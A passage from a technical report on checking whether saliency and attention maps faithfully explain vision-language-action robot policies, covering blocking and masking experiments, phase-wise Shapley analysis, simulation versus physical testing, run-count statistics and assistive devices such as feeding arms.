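The method passes if it separates policies that use the cue from those that don't with an acceptable error rate. The number of policies tested limits how low an error rate the engineer can claim. If the maps show the cue in all 20 policies that use it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A sticker is also easier to find than a cue such as the room's lighting, which has no single location.

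The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out a proof that Integrated Gradients or SHAP never misses a cue. Suppose someone flags 30% of policies at random as relying on the collar. On average, they will catch 30% of the policies that do and correctly clear 70% of those that don't, and these two rates add up to 100%. No rule based only on these methods' scores can guarantee a higher sum across all the networks that an ordinary architecture can represent.

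Integrated Gradients compares the real image with a reference image, often a black one. Suppose the collar's effect on the spoon's position simply adds to the effects of the other inputs. If the policy puts the spoon in the same place for a black collar and for the user's light grey one, the collar scores zero, just as it would if the policy ignored collars. Yet a mid-grey collar might still move the spoon 10 mm.

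Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a plain gradient is more reliable if the question is only about very small changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. It also proved a positive result for scores for groups of inputs, which supports testing the collar as a whole rather than pixel by pixel.

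### The dispute over attention as explanation

A separate dispute about attention weights began in 2019 with networks that process text. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. If so, a map of the weights could not be the only explanation of that prediction. They also found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words.

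Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input while leaving the rest of the network alone, so a trained network might not produce those alternative weights. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. In one of their tests, they made all the attention weights equal and retrained the network. If the network performs just as well, the task didn't need attention, and the attention weights explain little.

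Recent work on robots tests particular routes through the network instead of the general question. In the blocking experiments in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues also recorded how strongly π0.5's action tokens attended to the moved object. Blocking the instruction's route through the image reduced both this attention and the number of reaches. Blocking the direct route to the actions made the arm reach the object more often but hardly changed the attention, so an attention map would not have shown the improvement.

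The direct route also seemed harmless in familiar scenes, where π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts without it. Its effect appeared only after the object had moved, so an engineer should repeat the blocking test in scenes where the suspected shortcut and the correct behaviour would take the robot to different places.

The researchers then corrected the policy by strengthening the contribution of the route through the image and subtracting that of the direct route at each denoising step. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, this raised the rate at which the arm reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. These gains are better evidence than a map that the routes they identified affect the policy's behavior.

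### Blocking attention in VLA-Trace

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines attention maps, blocked routes and hidden objects. It focuses on π0.5 and on OpenVLA, an open-source model that outputs actions as a sequence of tokens.

They first measured where the action tokens' attention fell during long simulated tasks. If $A_j$ is the attention on patch $j$, $M$ is the set of patches showing the robot and the task objects, and $H$ is the 10% of patches with the most attention, the scores are

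$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{j\in M}A_j}{\sum_j A_j}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{90} = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|}$$

The peak-hit rate is how often the single brightest patch lies in $M$.

| Model | Attention mass | Overlap (IoU) | Overlap with objects only | Peak-hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 63% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 63% |
| OpenVLA | 59% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 96% |

The overlap measure has a ceiling that can make the scores look low. If the robot and objects fill 40% of the image, even a map whose brightest tenth lies entirely on them scores only 0.25. The attention mass on them is also hard to judge without knowing how much of the image they fill. The attention did follow the task, moving from the stove to the moka pot when the robot had to switch on the stove and then place the pot on it.

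The researchers blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, and ran each set of tasks 200 times. A route counts as necessary if blocking it lowers the success rate and blocking a supposedly unimportant route does not. The table gives π0.5's success rates on four sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Blocked route | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
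| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| From images to actions | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| From all text to actions | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| From instruction words to actions | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Between images and text | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Between images and text, and from all text to actions | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

π0.5 clearly needs its actions to draw on the images. OpenVLA behaved differently. Blocking its images during action generation lowered its average success rate from 70.5% to 23.4%, but blocking the text lowered it to zero.

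The long tasks show that this test can easily overstate how much the actions depend on the instruction. Blocking all the text lowered π0.5's score by 54.5 points, but much of that drop came from tokens that carry no instruction of their own. Blocking only the start marker and the line break lowered the score by 36 points, while blocking only the instruction's words lowered it by 7.5.

In the last two rows, blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success on the long tasks to zero, but also blocking the text from the actions raised it to 71.5%. The exchange can't be strictly necessary if the robot succeeds without it. More likely, text that the network had not combined with the images disrupted the actions. Blocking can break a network as well as remove information, and Shi and colleagues caution against equating these failures with those a robot would have in ordinary use.

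With both text routes cut, the instruction cannot influence the actions, so 71.5% is roughly how often the policy can work out a long task from the scene alone. On the Goal tasks, where ten instructions share one scene, it succeeded 10.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

### Where attention and masking disagree

Shi and colleagues also hid parts of the images throughout each run by painting over a region in the colour of its surroundings, blacking it out, or reducing it to a coarse mosaic. The table shows how many percentage points each change took off the average success rate. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.

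| Hidden region and fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object, background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Gripper, background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper, black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Robot except gripper, background colour | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| Background, black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background, mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

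The results broadly agree with the attention maps, since the robot and the target received most of the attention and hiding them reduced performance the most. But you could not tell from the attention scores how differently the two main models depend on the arm. Both put about 60% of their attention on the robot and objects, yet hiding all of the arm except the gripper lowered performance by only 7 points for π0.5 and by 46.5 for OpenVLA.

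Blacking out the background, which contains neither the robot nor the task objects, lowered all three models' success rates by at least 25 points. In one long task, π0.5's success rate fell from 64% to zero. The researchers conclude that the policies use the general layout of the scene. The mosaic keeps the layout but removes detail, and its small effect fits this explanation. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar black area, which is much larger than the other masks. Under either explanation, the background was not safe to change, even though 63% of the attention was on relevant regions.

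The colour used to mask a region can matter more than which region is masked. On the Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded 95.6% of the time with normal images, 97.4% with the gripper blacked out, and 3.2% with it painted in the background colour. A black gripper still has a visible outline, which was apparently enough for the policy to succeed. Someone who tested only black would have concluded that the policy doesn't need the gripper to be visible.

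### Edited instructions

Attention on the right object doesn't mean that the robot will follow a new instruction. Shi and colleagues changed an object's name in seven instructions, for example from "tomato sauce" to "ketchup". In four cases the success rate rose or stayed within 10 points of its original value. In the other three it fell to 30% from between 75% and 90%. They conclude that the policy often carries on with the task it associates with the scene. This interpretation holds only if success was measured on the original task, because a high score on the new task would mean that the robot had followed the new instruction.

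Zhang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by recording where the gripper first closed. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, three of their six VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the location used in the original task. The three models in the π family mostly went to where the newly named object had been during training. In both groups, a map centred on whichever object was at that location would look reasonable. However, the first group needs training that makes it respond to instructions, while the second needs training with objects in new places.

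### Human gaze as a reference

Comparing a map with where people look, or with regions that experts mark, tests plausibility. Sadanandan and Behzadan's results show that a map can become much more plausible without becoming more faithful to what the model uses. After further training, the brightest point of MedGemma's attention fell inside the radiologists' outline in 43% of images, up from 7%. On another set of X-rays, the correlation between the attention on each patch and that patch's effect on the answer went from −0.10 to −0.17.

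Guo and colleagues present the best case for comparing maps with human gaze. As their Atari agents trained, the similarity between the agents' maps and human gaze correlated with the game score, at 0.81 on average. Similarity to a model of eye-catching colours and edges had an average correlation of −0.26 with the score, so the agents were not just becoming more sensitive to such features. However, both the score and the similarity to gaze tend to rise with training, so the correlation does not show that attending to the same places as people made the agents play better.

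Some differences from human gaze are also harmless. When the researchers made a Breakout agent value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, its saliency shifted from the ball to the number of lives left, which people can remember without looking. A robot differs from people in more ways, since it can sense its joint angles without looking and may have a camera on its wrist. A mismatch with gaze can suggest an object to test, but it isn't a fault in itself, and the test is still needed when the saliency matches gaze.

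### Policies trained to produce good maps

Some developers now train the attention directly. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used a separate network to predict where a person would look in each camera image. They then added a penalty for any difference between this predicted gaze $G$ and the policy's attention $S$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, S)$$

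Success on the LIBERO Spatial tasks rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

*A3-VLA* (2026) uses object masks instead of gaze. Its penalty applies only while the share of attention on the target or the robot is below a minimum $\eta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \Big[\max\Big(0,\; \eta - \sum_{j\in C} A_j\Big)\Big]^2$$

where $C$ is the set of patches showing the target or the robot. Together with a second penalty that ties the target's visual features to the instruction, this raised π0's average success rate on one set of tasks from 47% to 64%.

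The gains in success are useful, but the attention maps of such a policy are no longer independent evidence of what it uses, as with the policy trained to attend to its point of contact. Both methods act on attention in the last layer of the vision-language network, from the words of the instruction (and, in *A3-VLA*, the robot's state) to the image. The action tokens can use the image without going through those attention weights, so a policy could keep the penalty low and still base its actions on the tablecloth.

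Pani and Yang suggest that maps resembling human gaze will increase people's trust in the robot. That would be a problem if training had made the maps more convincing but no more faithful to what the policy uses. To test whether training changed what the policy relies on, an engineer should compare the policy with an otherwise identical one trained without the penalty. If the new policy depends less on the background, changing the background should move its actions less. The manufacturer should base its release limit on that difference in movement, because the policy's training did not directly target it.

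## Testing over complete runs, in simulation and on the physical robot

Most saliency methods measure how much an input affects the policy's next action. But each action changes what the robot's sensors detect next, so a small change in one action can grow until the task fails, or the policy can correct it using later observations. The engineer has to test complete runs to find out which happens.

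### How a small error grows or disappears

Suppose a new collar pushes the feeding arm's spoon 0.5 mm off course at every query of the policy, and the final approach takes 20 queries. Let $e_t$ be the spoon's error after $t$ queries, $b$ the push, and $g$ the fraction of the existing error that the policy corrects each time:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-g)\,e_t + b$$

If the policy corrects none of the error ($g = 0$), the error reaches 10 mm, over the 6 mm limit. If it corrects a quarter of the error at each query, the error levels off at $b/g$, or 2 mm. A saliency map from a single query would give the collar the same score in both cases.

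A single-query map can also miss the input that makes the corrections possible. While the spoon is on course, hiding the wrist camera may hardly change the next action, because there is nothing to correct, but losing that camera for the whole approach could reduce $g$ to zero. Some errors can't be corrected even with a perfect view of the plate, such as when the fork has knocked the food onto the floor.

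### Which sensor matters in which phase

Shi and colleagues hid part of the image for the whole run, which tests whether the policy needs that region but not when it needs it. *IMPACT-VLA* divides each run into phases and measures how much each input contributes to success in each phase. It applies this method to OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated LIBERO tasks.

The analysis starts from one successful run of the task. A statistical test divides the run into phases by finding the moments when the robot's movement changes, for example when it stops approaching an object and starts lifting it. The policy reads its inputs only once every eight actions, so the researchers moved each boundary between phases to the nearest point where it reads them. This gave three to six phases per task. They then paired each phase with each of four inputs: the fixed camera, the wrist camera, proprioception and the instruction.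 Each pair is called a block, such as "wrist camera during the second phase".

To remove a block, the program replaces that input during that phase with an average image, an average joint reading or an empty instruction. The robot then repeats the whole task from the same starting position. Its later observations come from wherever the altered actions take it, not from the recording.

Removing one block at a time can understate the importance of inputs that back each other up, such as two cameras that both see the bowl. *IMPACT-VLA* therefore uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players who work together. The program starts with every block removed, restores the blocks one by one in a random order, and runs the task after each step. A block gains credit when restoring it turns a failure into a success, and loses credit when it does the reverse. Over $L =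 128$ random orders, the score of block $b$ is

$$\hat\phi_b = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[V(P_\ell \cup \{b\}) - V(P_\ell)\Big]$$

where $P_\ell$ is the set of blocks restored before $b$ in order $\ell$, and $V$ is 1 if the run succeeds with only those blocks and 0 if it fails.

A task with five phases has 20 blocks, so testing 128 orders takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs, while trying every combination would take more than a million. The researchers checked this shortcut on artificial games whose exact values they could calculate, and 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

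In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. On the Goal tasks, for example, the instruction mattered early, and the wrist camera and proprioception mattered more later. Of the 92 changes, 55 were partial, meaning that at least one input ranked first, alone or tied, both before and after. An average over the whole run would still hide the pattern, so the feeding arm's engineers should analyse picking up the food separately from approaching the face.

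The researchers tested the rankings by deletion and insertion, this time with complete runs. They removed the top one to five blocks and measured how much success fell, then kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained.

| How the method ranks blocks | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from complete runs | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when one block is missing | 0.780 | 0.017 |
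| Change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by the change in the next action did much better than chance, so single-query maps are useful for finding candidates. But they missed some inputs that decided the outcome, and the gap between 0.670 and 0.810 was statistically clear. Insertion scores are low for every method because a robot given at most five of its roughly 20 blocks usually fails, regardless of which blocks it gets.

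In the deletion test, Shapley values had no clear advantage over removing one block at a time. On a physical robot, at a minute per run, the 2,688 runs for Shapley values would take about 45 hours for one task. Removing each of 20 blocks in turn, with 20 runs per block and 20 normal runs for comparison, would take seven hours.

### Success without returning to the path

The researchers also looked at pairs of blocks in which a later input seemed able to stand in for an earlier one. When they removed the earlier input, the robot hand's average distance from its original path grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm over the run. Yet in 81% of the cases they examined, the later input made up for the loss, meaning it raised the success rate by more than it did when nothing was missing. In 62.5%, it did so without bringing the hand back towards the original path.

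These percentages need some caution. The program compared positions at the same moment in each run, so a robot that followed the same route a second late would count as off the path. The researchers also acknowledge that their definition of making up for a loss overlaps with how they chose the pairs.

A feeding arm should not be judged only by whether the food arrives, because a spoon that is 10 cm off its path can pass very close to an eye and still reach the mouth. Engineers should record the path, speed and contact force in every run, and count the run as a failure if any of them exceeds its limit.

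*IMPACT-VLA* covers one model, in simulation, with one successful reference run per task. Another successful run might have different phases, and the paper does not analyse runs that started to fail without any intervention, which an accident investigator would care about. The phase boundaries also stay at fixed times, so if removing an early input slows the robot down, the program may hide the wrist camera for "phase three" while the robot is still in phase two. Finally, each block covers a whole sensor, so the analysis could show that the wrist camera matters during the approach, but not whether the policy uses it to see the mouth or the collar.

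### What simulation hides

Success in simulation can be a poor predictor of success on the physical robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 runs of the same task on a physical arm. The figures come from *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system that automatically resets the scene and scores the runs on a real robot.

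Simulations that copy the real scene more closely predict real success rates better. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) also found a strong correlation for most policies, but some policies were more sensitive than others to visual differences between simulation and reality.

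A correlation between success rates in simulation and on the physical robot doesn't establish that a policy relies on the same inputs in both. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) ran Octo, a robot policy trained on real recordings, in an industrial simulation. Its performance dropped sharply although the task and the images differed little from its training data, and the researchers used a modified version of Grad-CAM to see where it was focusing incorrectly. Before relying on saliency maps from a simulator, an engineer should photograph some of the same scenes in reality and check that the attention profiles for the real and simulated images match.

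Lighting is one of the hardest things to simulate well. In *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026), a policy that learned to crop its camera image to the useful region kept 78.3% of its success rate when the researchers changed the scene's appearance, including with lights that overexposed the wrist camera. A competing method sometimes cropped the wrong region and had to rely on the wrist camera, so it failed when the light washed out a white cup or the cup was out of view. On a feeding arm, the spoon, steam or the user's hand could similarly block the camera's view.

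Camera positions are also known exactly in simulation, but on a real robot a camera can slip, as one did in Nanavati and colleagues' home trial. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed the height of a table by a few centimetres, which moved every object relative to the overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from about 65% to about 10%, even though its training had included many object positions. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference to the success rate. Engineers can test for calibration drift by deliberately tilting the camera as far as it might plausibly slip.

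Delay is easy to overlook because a simulator can pause while the policy computes. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that a controller running 1,000 times a second can still react slowly if the cameras and communication are slow. The policy Zhang and colleagues timed takes 0.079 seconds to compute, and a user's head moving at 10 cm a second travels about 8 mm in that time. If the robot carries out eight actions, at 20 a second, before it queries the policy again, the head travels 4 cm between queries.

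Physical robots wear out, unlike simulated ones. Their motors heat up, their gripper pads become smooth and food splashes onto their camera lenses. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that *AutoEval*'s arm completed about 850 runs in 24 hours but needed regular pauses to cool down. It predicts that a hand driven by artificial tendons would need several days for the same work.

### Replaying recorded data

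Tests on the physical robot's policy can begin with the motors off. The engineer feeds recorded images and sensor readings into the policy, alters part of the input, and compares the policy's commands before and after the change. Zhang and colleagues computed their saliency maps this way. In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked camera views and blurred small regions in recorded demonstrations, then measured how much less accurately the policy predicted the demonstrated action. They kept the random starting noise the same in each comparison.

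Replay can also help testers choose which physical tests to run. Majumdar and colleagues used an image-editing model to add changes such as blue light or a rubbish bin to photographs of the robot's workspace. For each of 12 changes, they made 100 edited images and measured how much the policy's internal response to each one differed from its responses to ordinary images. They used the share of unusual responses as the policy's predicted failure rate under that change.

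They then made the same changes in reality. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another, and the predicted rankings of the changes had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with the real rankings. These predictions are accurate enough to decide what to test first. But the edited images lacked the shadows that real lamps would cast, and an added object had different shapes in the two cameras' images. Image editing also can't represent invisible changes, such as a heavier cup.

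A more basic limit of replay is that the next recorded image is the same whatever the policy does, so replay can't show whether the policy would have corrected its error. *AutoEval* found that a policy's average error on recorded data did not reliably predict its performance on the real robot. A successful replay doesn't justify letting the robot near a person, although a failed one, such as a large jump in the spoon's path when the collar changes, is a good reason to stop.

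### Altering the inputs of a moving robot

In the next stage, the engineer alters the policy's inputs while the robot moves, with nobody within its reach. Masking a camera on a moving robot is dangerous because the robot doesn't necessarily stop when the policy loses its images. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which VLAs kept producing similar actions with all their images hidden. An arm in that state would carry out a memorised movement with no way of detecting a hand in its path.

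An unfamiliar grey image could instead cause a sudden movement. The danger continues after the mask is removed, because the robot may still have to finish the actions it chose while the image was masked, and by then it may be in a position that never occurred in training. In *IMPACT-VLA*, losing one input for one phase put the hand an average of 10 cm off its path, and individual runs may have deviated further.

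The masking program should alter only the copy of the image that goes to the policy, so that any separate safety system keeps an unaltered view. Limits on speed and force should work without cameras. For the feeding arm, a mannequin's head with a force sensor can take the user's place. The first runs should use brief masks and slow movements, but the engineers also need some runs at full speed, because a slow arm gives the policy more chances to correct itself.

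*Not All Features Are Created Equal* includes a well-controlled physical test of this kind, although the test altered the network's internal activity instead of its input images. The researchers trained π0.5 to do seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e industrial arm. While the arm was doing one task, they replaced the activity in two layers of the action expert with activity recorded during another. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks.

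| Change to the network | Stacked blocks when asked to move the toy | Moved the toy when asked to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random change of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The last row shows that disturbing the network was not enough to make the arm switch tasks. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs with the recorded activity in place, the arm went to the old position and either picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on nothing. The unaltered policy went to the new position, so the result concerns what those two layers encode, not the robot's normal behavior. It also shows how far from the visible objects an arm may reach during such a test.

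*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) compared two saliency methods by their effect on a physical arm's success rate. The arm, controlled by the Octo policy, had to put a carrot on a plate, and succeeded 67% of the time in a tidy scene. Adding five irrelevant objects, such as a towel and a doughnut, lowered the success rate by 40%. The researchers then erased some of these objects from the policy's images. The success rate returned to its original level when they chose which objects to erase by blurring each one and measuring the change in the policy's action, but not when they chose with Grad-CAM. This suggests that Grad-CAM missed some of the objects that were disrupting the policy.

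In the blurring method, an object counted as influential if blurring it changed the hand's predicted movement by just 2 mm per action on average. The researchers did 30 runs per method, so a measured success rate of 67% is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 81%.

### Changing the real scene

Replacing the collar with a different one avoids unfamiliar grey patches and gives all of the robot's sensors consistent information. Majumdar and colleagues made their 12 changes to the real workspace: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person and the new table height. They ran each of two policies at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 runs in total. They then trained one of the policies on about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predictions. Its success rate rose by a factor of two to seven under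 those changes, and also improved under other colours of light and table.

A physical test can also show whether better-looking attention has made a policy more robust. Zhu and colleagues used their replay results to train π0.5 to attend to the regions that affected its actions. The share of its attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16% to 36%. Its success rate rose from 77% to 91.5% over four precise assembly tasks, with 50 runs per task for each policy.

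They then repeated one task, joining two LEGO bricks, with changes to the scene.

| Scene | π0.5 | π0.5 with trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Extra bricks nearby | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Strong lamp | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The trained attention gave no measurable protection against the lamp, and chance could easily explain the two extra successes among the bricks.

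Conditions drift during a day of tests, so the engineer should run trials with the old and new collars in random order within each session. Comparing results from different places is even harder. *RoboArena* (2025) describes reproducing the same lighting, camera angles and backgrounds across institutions as extremely challenging, so it compares policies in pairs at each site without telling the evaluator which is which.

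People also make mistakes when they score runs. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a large study by the Toyota Research Institute, a second group checked the evaluators' detailed scores and corrected those for five runs. For the feeding arm, a motion tracker on the spoon would remove most of the need for human judgement.

### Supervised use

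Once the robot has stayed within its limits in tests with real changes to the scene, people can use it under supervision, starting with trained staff who can move away from it. Trials with disabled users need preparation specific to the device.

The manufacturer should decide in advance how to count runs that the supervisor stops. Leaving them out would make the policy look safer than it is, because the supervisor steps in at the most dangerous moments. Counting them all as failures is simple and cautious, but a nervous supervisor can then make a good policy look bad. The engineers can record each stopped run and replay the last few seconds to see what the policy was about to do. They can also compute a saliency map for those seconds to help explain a real near miss.

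### How many runs are enough

If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

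| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |

Most published tests fall in the top rows of this table. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that 89 of 113 papers on robot hands reported a physical experiment, and 19 of those 89 omitted the number of runs. Among the 39 that reported the number of runs per condition, the most common number was 10.

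A test plan that allows one failure needs more runs, about 473, to support the same 1% limit, and the manufacturer has to choose the plan before testing starts. If the engineers retrain the policy after a failure, they have to restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

Even 3,000 perfect runs may not be enough for an assistive device. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who eats three meals a day of 30 mouthfuls each would experience a failure about every 11 days. That may be acceptable if a failure means dropped food, but not if it means an injured eye. Physical trials can't realistically show that serious injuries are rare enough, so the manufacturer also needs protection that doesn't depend on the policy, such as a limit on force.

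The required number of runs also applies to each condition separately. If the manufacturer wants a 1% limit for each of 20 collars under five kinds of lighting, it needs 300 runs for each of 100 combinations, which takes 500 hours. Choosing the combination at random for each run takes much less time, but it only supports a claim about the average. A policy could fail every time with one rare combination and still pass. A saliency map can save the most effort here, by helping testers choose which combinations to give their own 300 runs.

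Comparing two policies also takes more runs than most papers report. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs per policy. Pairing the runs so that both policies start from the same position helps. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 57 pairs for a 20-point difference.

Scoring how well each run went, instead of only recording whether it succeeded, can reduce the number of runs much further. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that uses such scores and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. According to the survey, the test needed 18 runs to establish a difference that took 80 with pass-or-fail results. The feeding arm's engineers already measure the spoon's displacement in millimetres, so about 18 runs might be enough to show that a new collar shifts the average path. Measuring how often the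 shift exceeds 6 mm would take many more, because that depends on rare, extreme runs.

Simulated runs can replace some of the physical ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real runs with many simulated ones and uses the real ones to correct the simulator's bias. According to the survey, this reduces the number of physical runs needed by up to a quarter if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well, but doesn't reduce it otherwise.

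### What breaks independence

The calculation assumes that each run gives new information. Three hundred runs with the same shirt, lamp and mannequin mostly test one situation 300 times. For claims about new objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects instead of runs, and calculates that estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes 93 different objects.

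A standard correction gives a rough idea of the loss. If the engineer does $m$ runs with each shirt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of runs with the same shirt, then $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 shirts, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs are worth about 81, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3.7%. If the shirt alone decides the outcome ($\rho = 1$), they are worth only 30, and the limit is about 10%.

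Shared equipment and operators can link runs in the same way, as *Physical AI* notes, and so can the state that one run leaves for the next. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated industrial tasks, the robot does one job after another without a reset. The paper warns that treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and it recommends counting the whole sequence as one run or correcting for the dependence. For a feeding arm, the first option would mean counting each meal as one run instead of each mouthful, since a bowl that slips at the start of a meal affects every mouthful after it.

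If no run fails, the pass-or-fail results contain no information about $\rho$. The engineers can estimate it from the spoon's displacement instead. If the displacement varies much more between shirts than between runs with the same shirt, they should test more shirts before adding more runs per shirt.

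## Adapting the analysis to prostheses, exoskeletons, wheelchairs and feeding arms

An engineer can usually see whether a bright patch in a camera image lies on the user's mouth or collar. Many assistive devices also use signals that nobody can check by eye, such as the small voltages that the user's muscles produce at the skin when they contract. These signals change when the user sweats, gets tired or puts the device on slightly differently.

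*Wearable technologies for assisted mobility in the real world*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, reviews the sensors in prostheses, exoskeletons and powered wheelchairs. The decoder is the part of the policy that works out the intended movement from the sensor signals. The table gives one hypothetical example for each device of a policy relying on the wrong input.

| Device | Typical inputs | What the policy should rely on | A wrong reliance and its effect |
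|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic hand | Muscle signals, arm motion | Muscles that the user tenses to make a grip | The arm's position: the hand opens when the user lifts a cup to a high shelf |
| Exoskeleton | Motion sensors on the leg and trunk, muscle signals | How the leg is moving and what the foot is standing on | The rhythm of steady walking: help comes too late on the first stair, and the wearer falls |
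| Powered wheelchair | Joystick, head or eye movements, cameras | The user's command and real obstacles | A shadow: the chair swerves towards a kerb |
| Feeding arm | Face camera, force sensor | The mouth's position and the user's readiness | A collar or headrest: the spoon hits the cheek |
| Brain-controlled arm | Electrical signals from the scalp | Brain activity linked to the imagined movement | Eye movements: the arm moves when the user glances sideways |

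Relevance can also depend on what the user wants. Gao and colleagues point out that a wheelchair shouldn't treat every object as an obstacle, because the user may want to pull up to a table or approach a person. A saliency map could highlight the table whether the chair is treating it as a destination or an obstacle, so the engineer has to check whether the chair steers towards or away from it, and whether that matches the user's command.

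### Scores by channel, time and frequency

A muscle or brain recording is a grid of numbers, with one row for each electrode (a channel) and one column for each moment. Gradients, relevance propagation and masking work on this grid much as they do on an image. If $S_{c,t}$ is the saliency of channel $c$ at time $t$, the channel's score over a time window $W$ is

$$h(c) = \sum_{t \in W} |S_{c,t}|$$

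The absolute value prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out.

To get a score for a frequency band, the engineer can filter that band out of one channel and measure how much the output changes:

$$S_{c,b} = d\big(\pi(x),\,\pi(x^{(c,b)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(c,b)}$ is the recording without band $b$ in channel $c$. In *From muscles to motion*, Andreas, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) kept muscle signals between 20 and 500 Hz and removed 50 Hz power-line hum. If a decoder without such filters responds most to frequencies below 20 Hz, it may be detecting cable or electrode movement instead of muscle activity.

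Saliency scores may be more dependable for channels than for individual moments. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, on sleep recordings. The two methods ranked the channels almost identically (a correlation of 0.93), but they agreed only moderately on which moments mattered, even in the three channels both ranked highest.

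### Two electrodes with the same signal

Neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same muscle activity, which makes their individual scores unstable. Suppose two electrodes carry exactly the same signal, with a strength of 10, and a decoder combines them to set how fast a prosthetic hand closes:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 give a closing speed of 10, so every such pair fits the training data equally well. The table shows four possible results of training. Each electrode's score is its weight multiplied by its signal.

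| Decoder | Weights | Score of electrode 1 | Score of electrode 2 | Speed if electrode 1 goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 and −1 | 20 | −10 | −10 |

All four decoders are equally accurate, and retraining could produce any of these maps. The two scores always add up to 10, so a score for the whole muscle region is stable. This is another reason to score groups of inputs, as *Sum-of-Parts* recommends.

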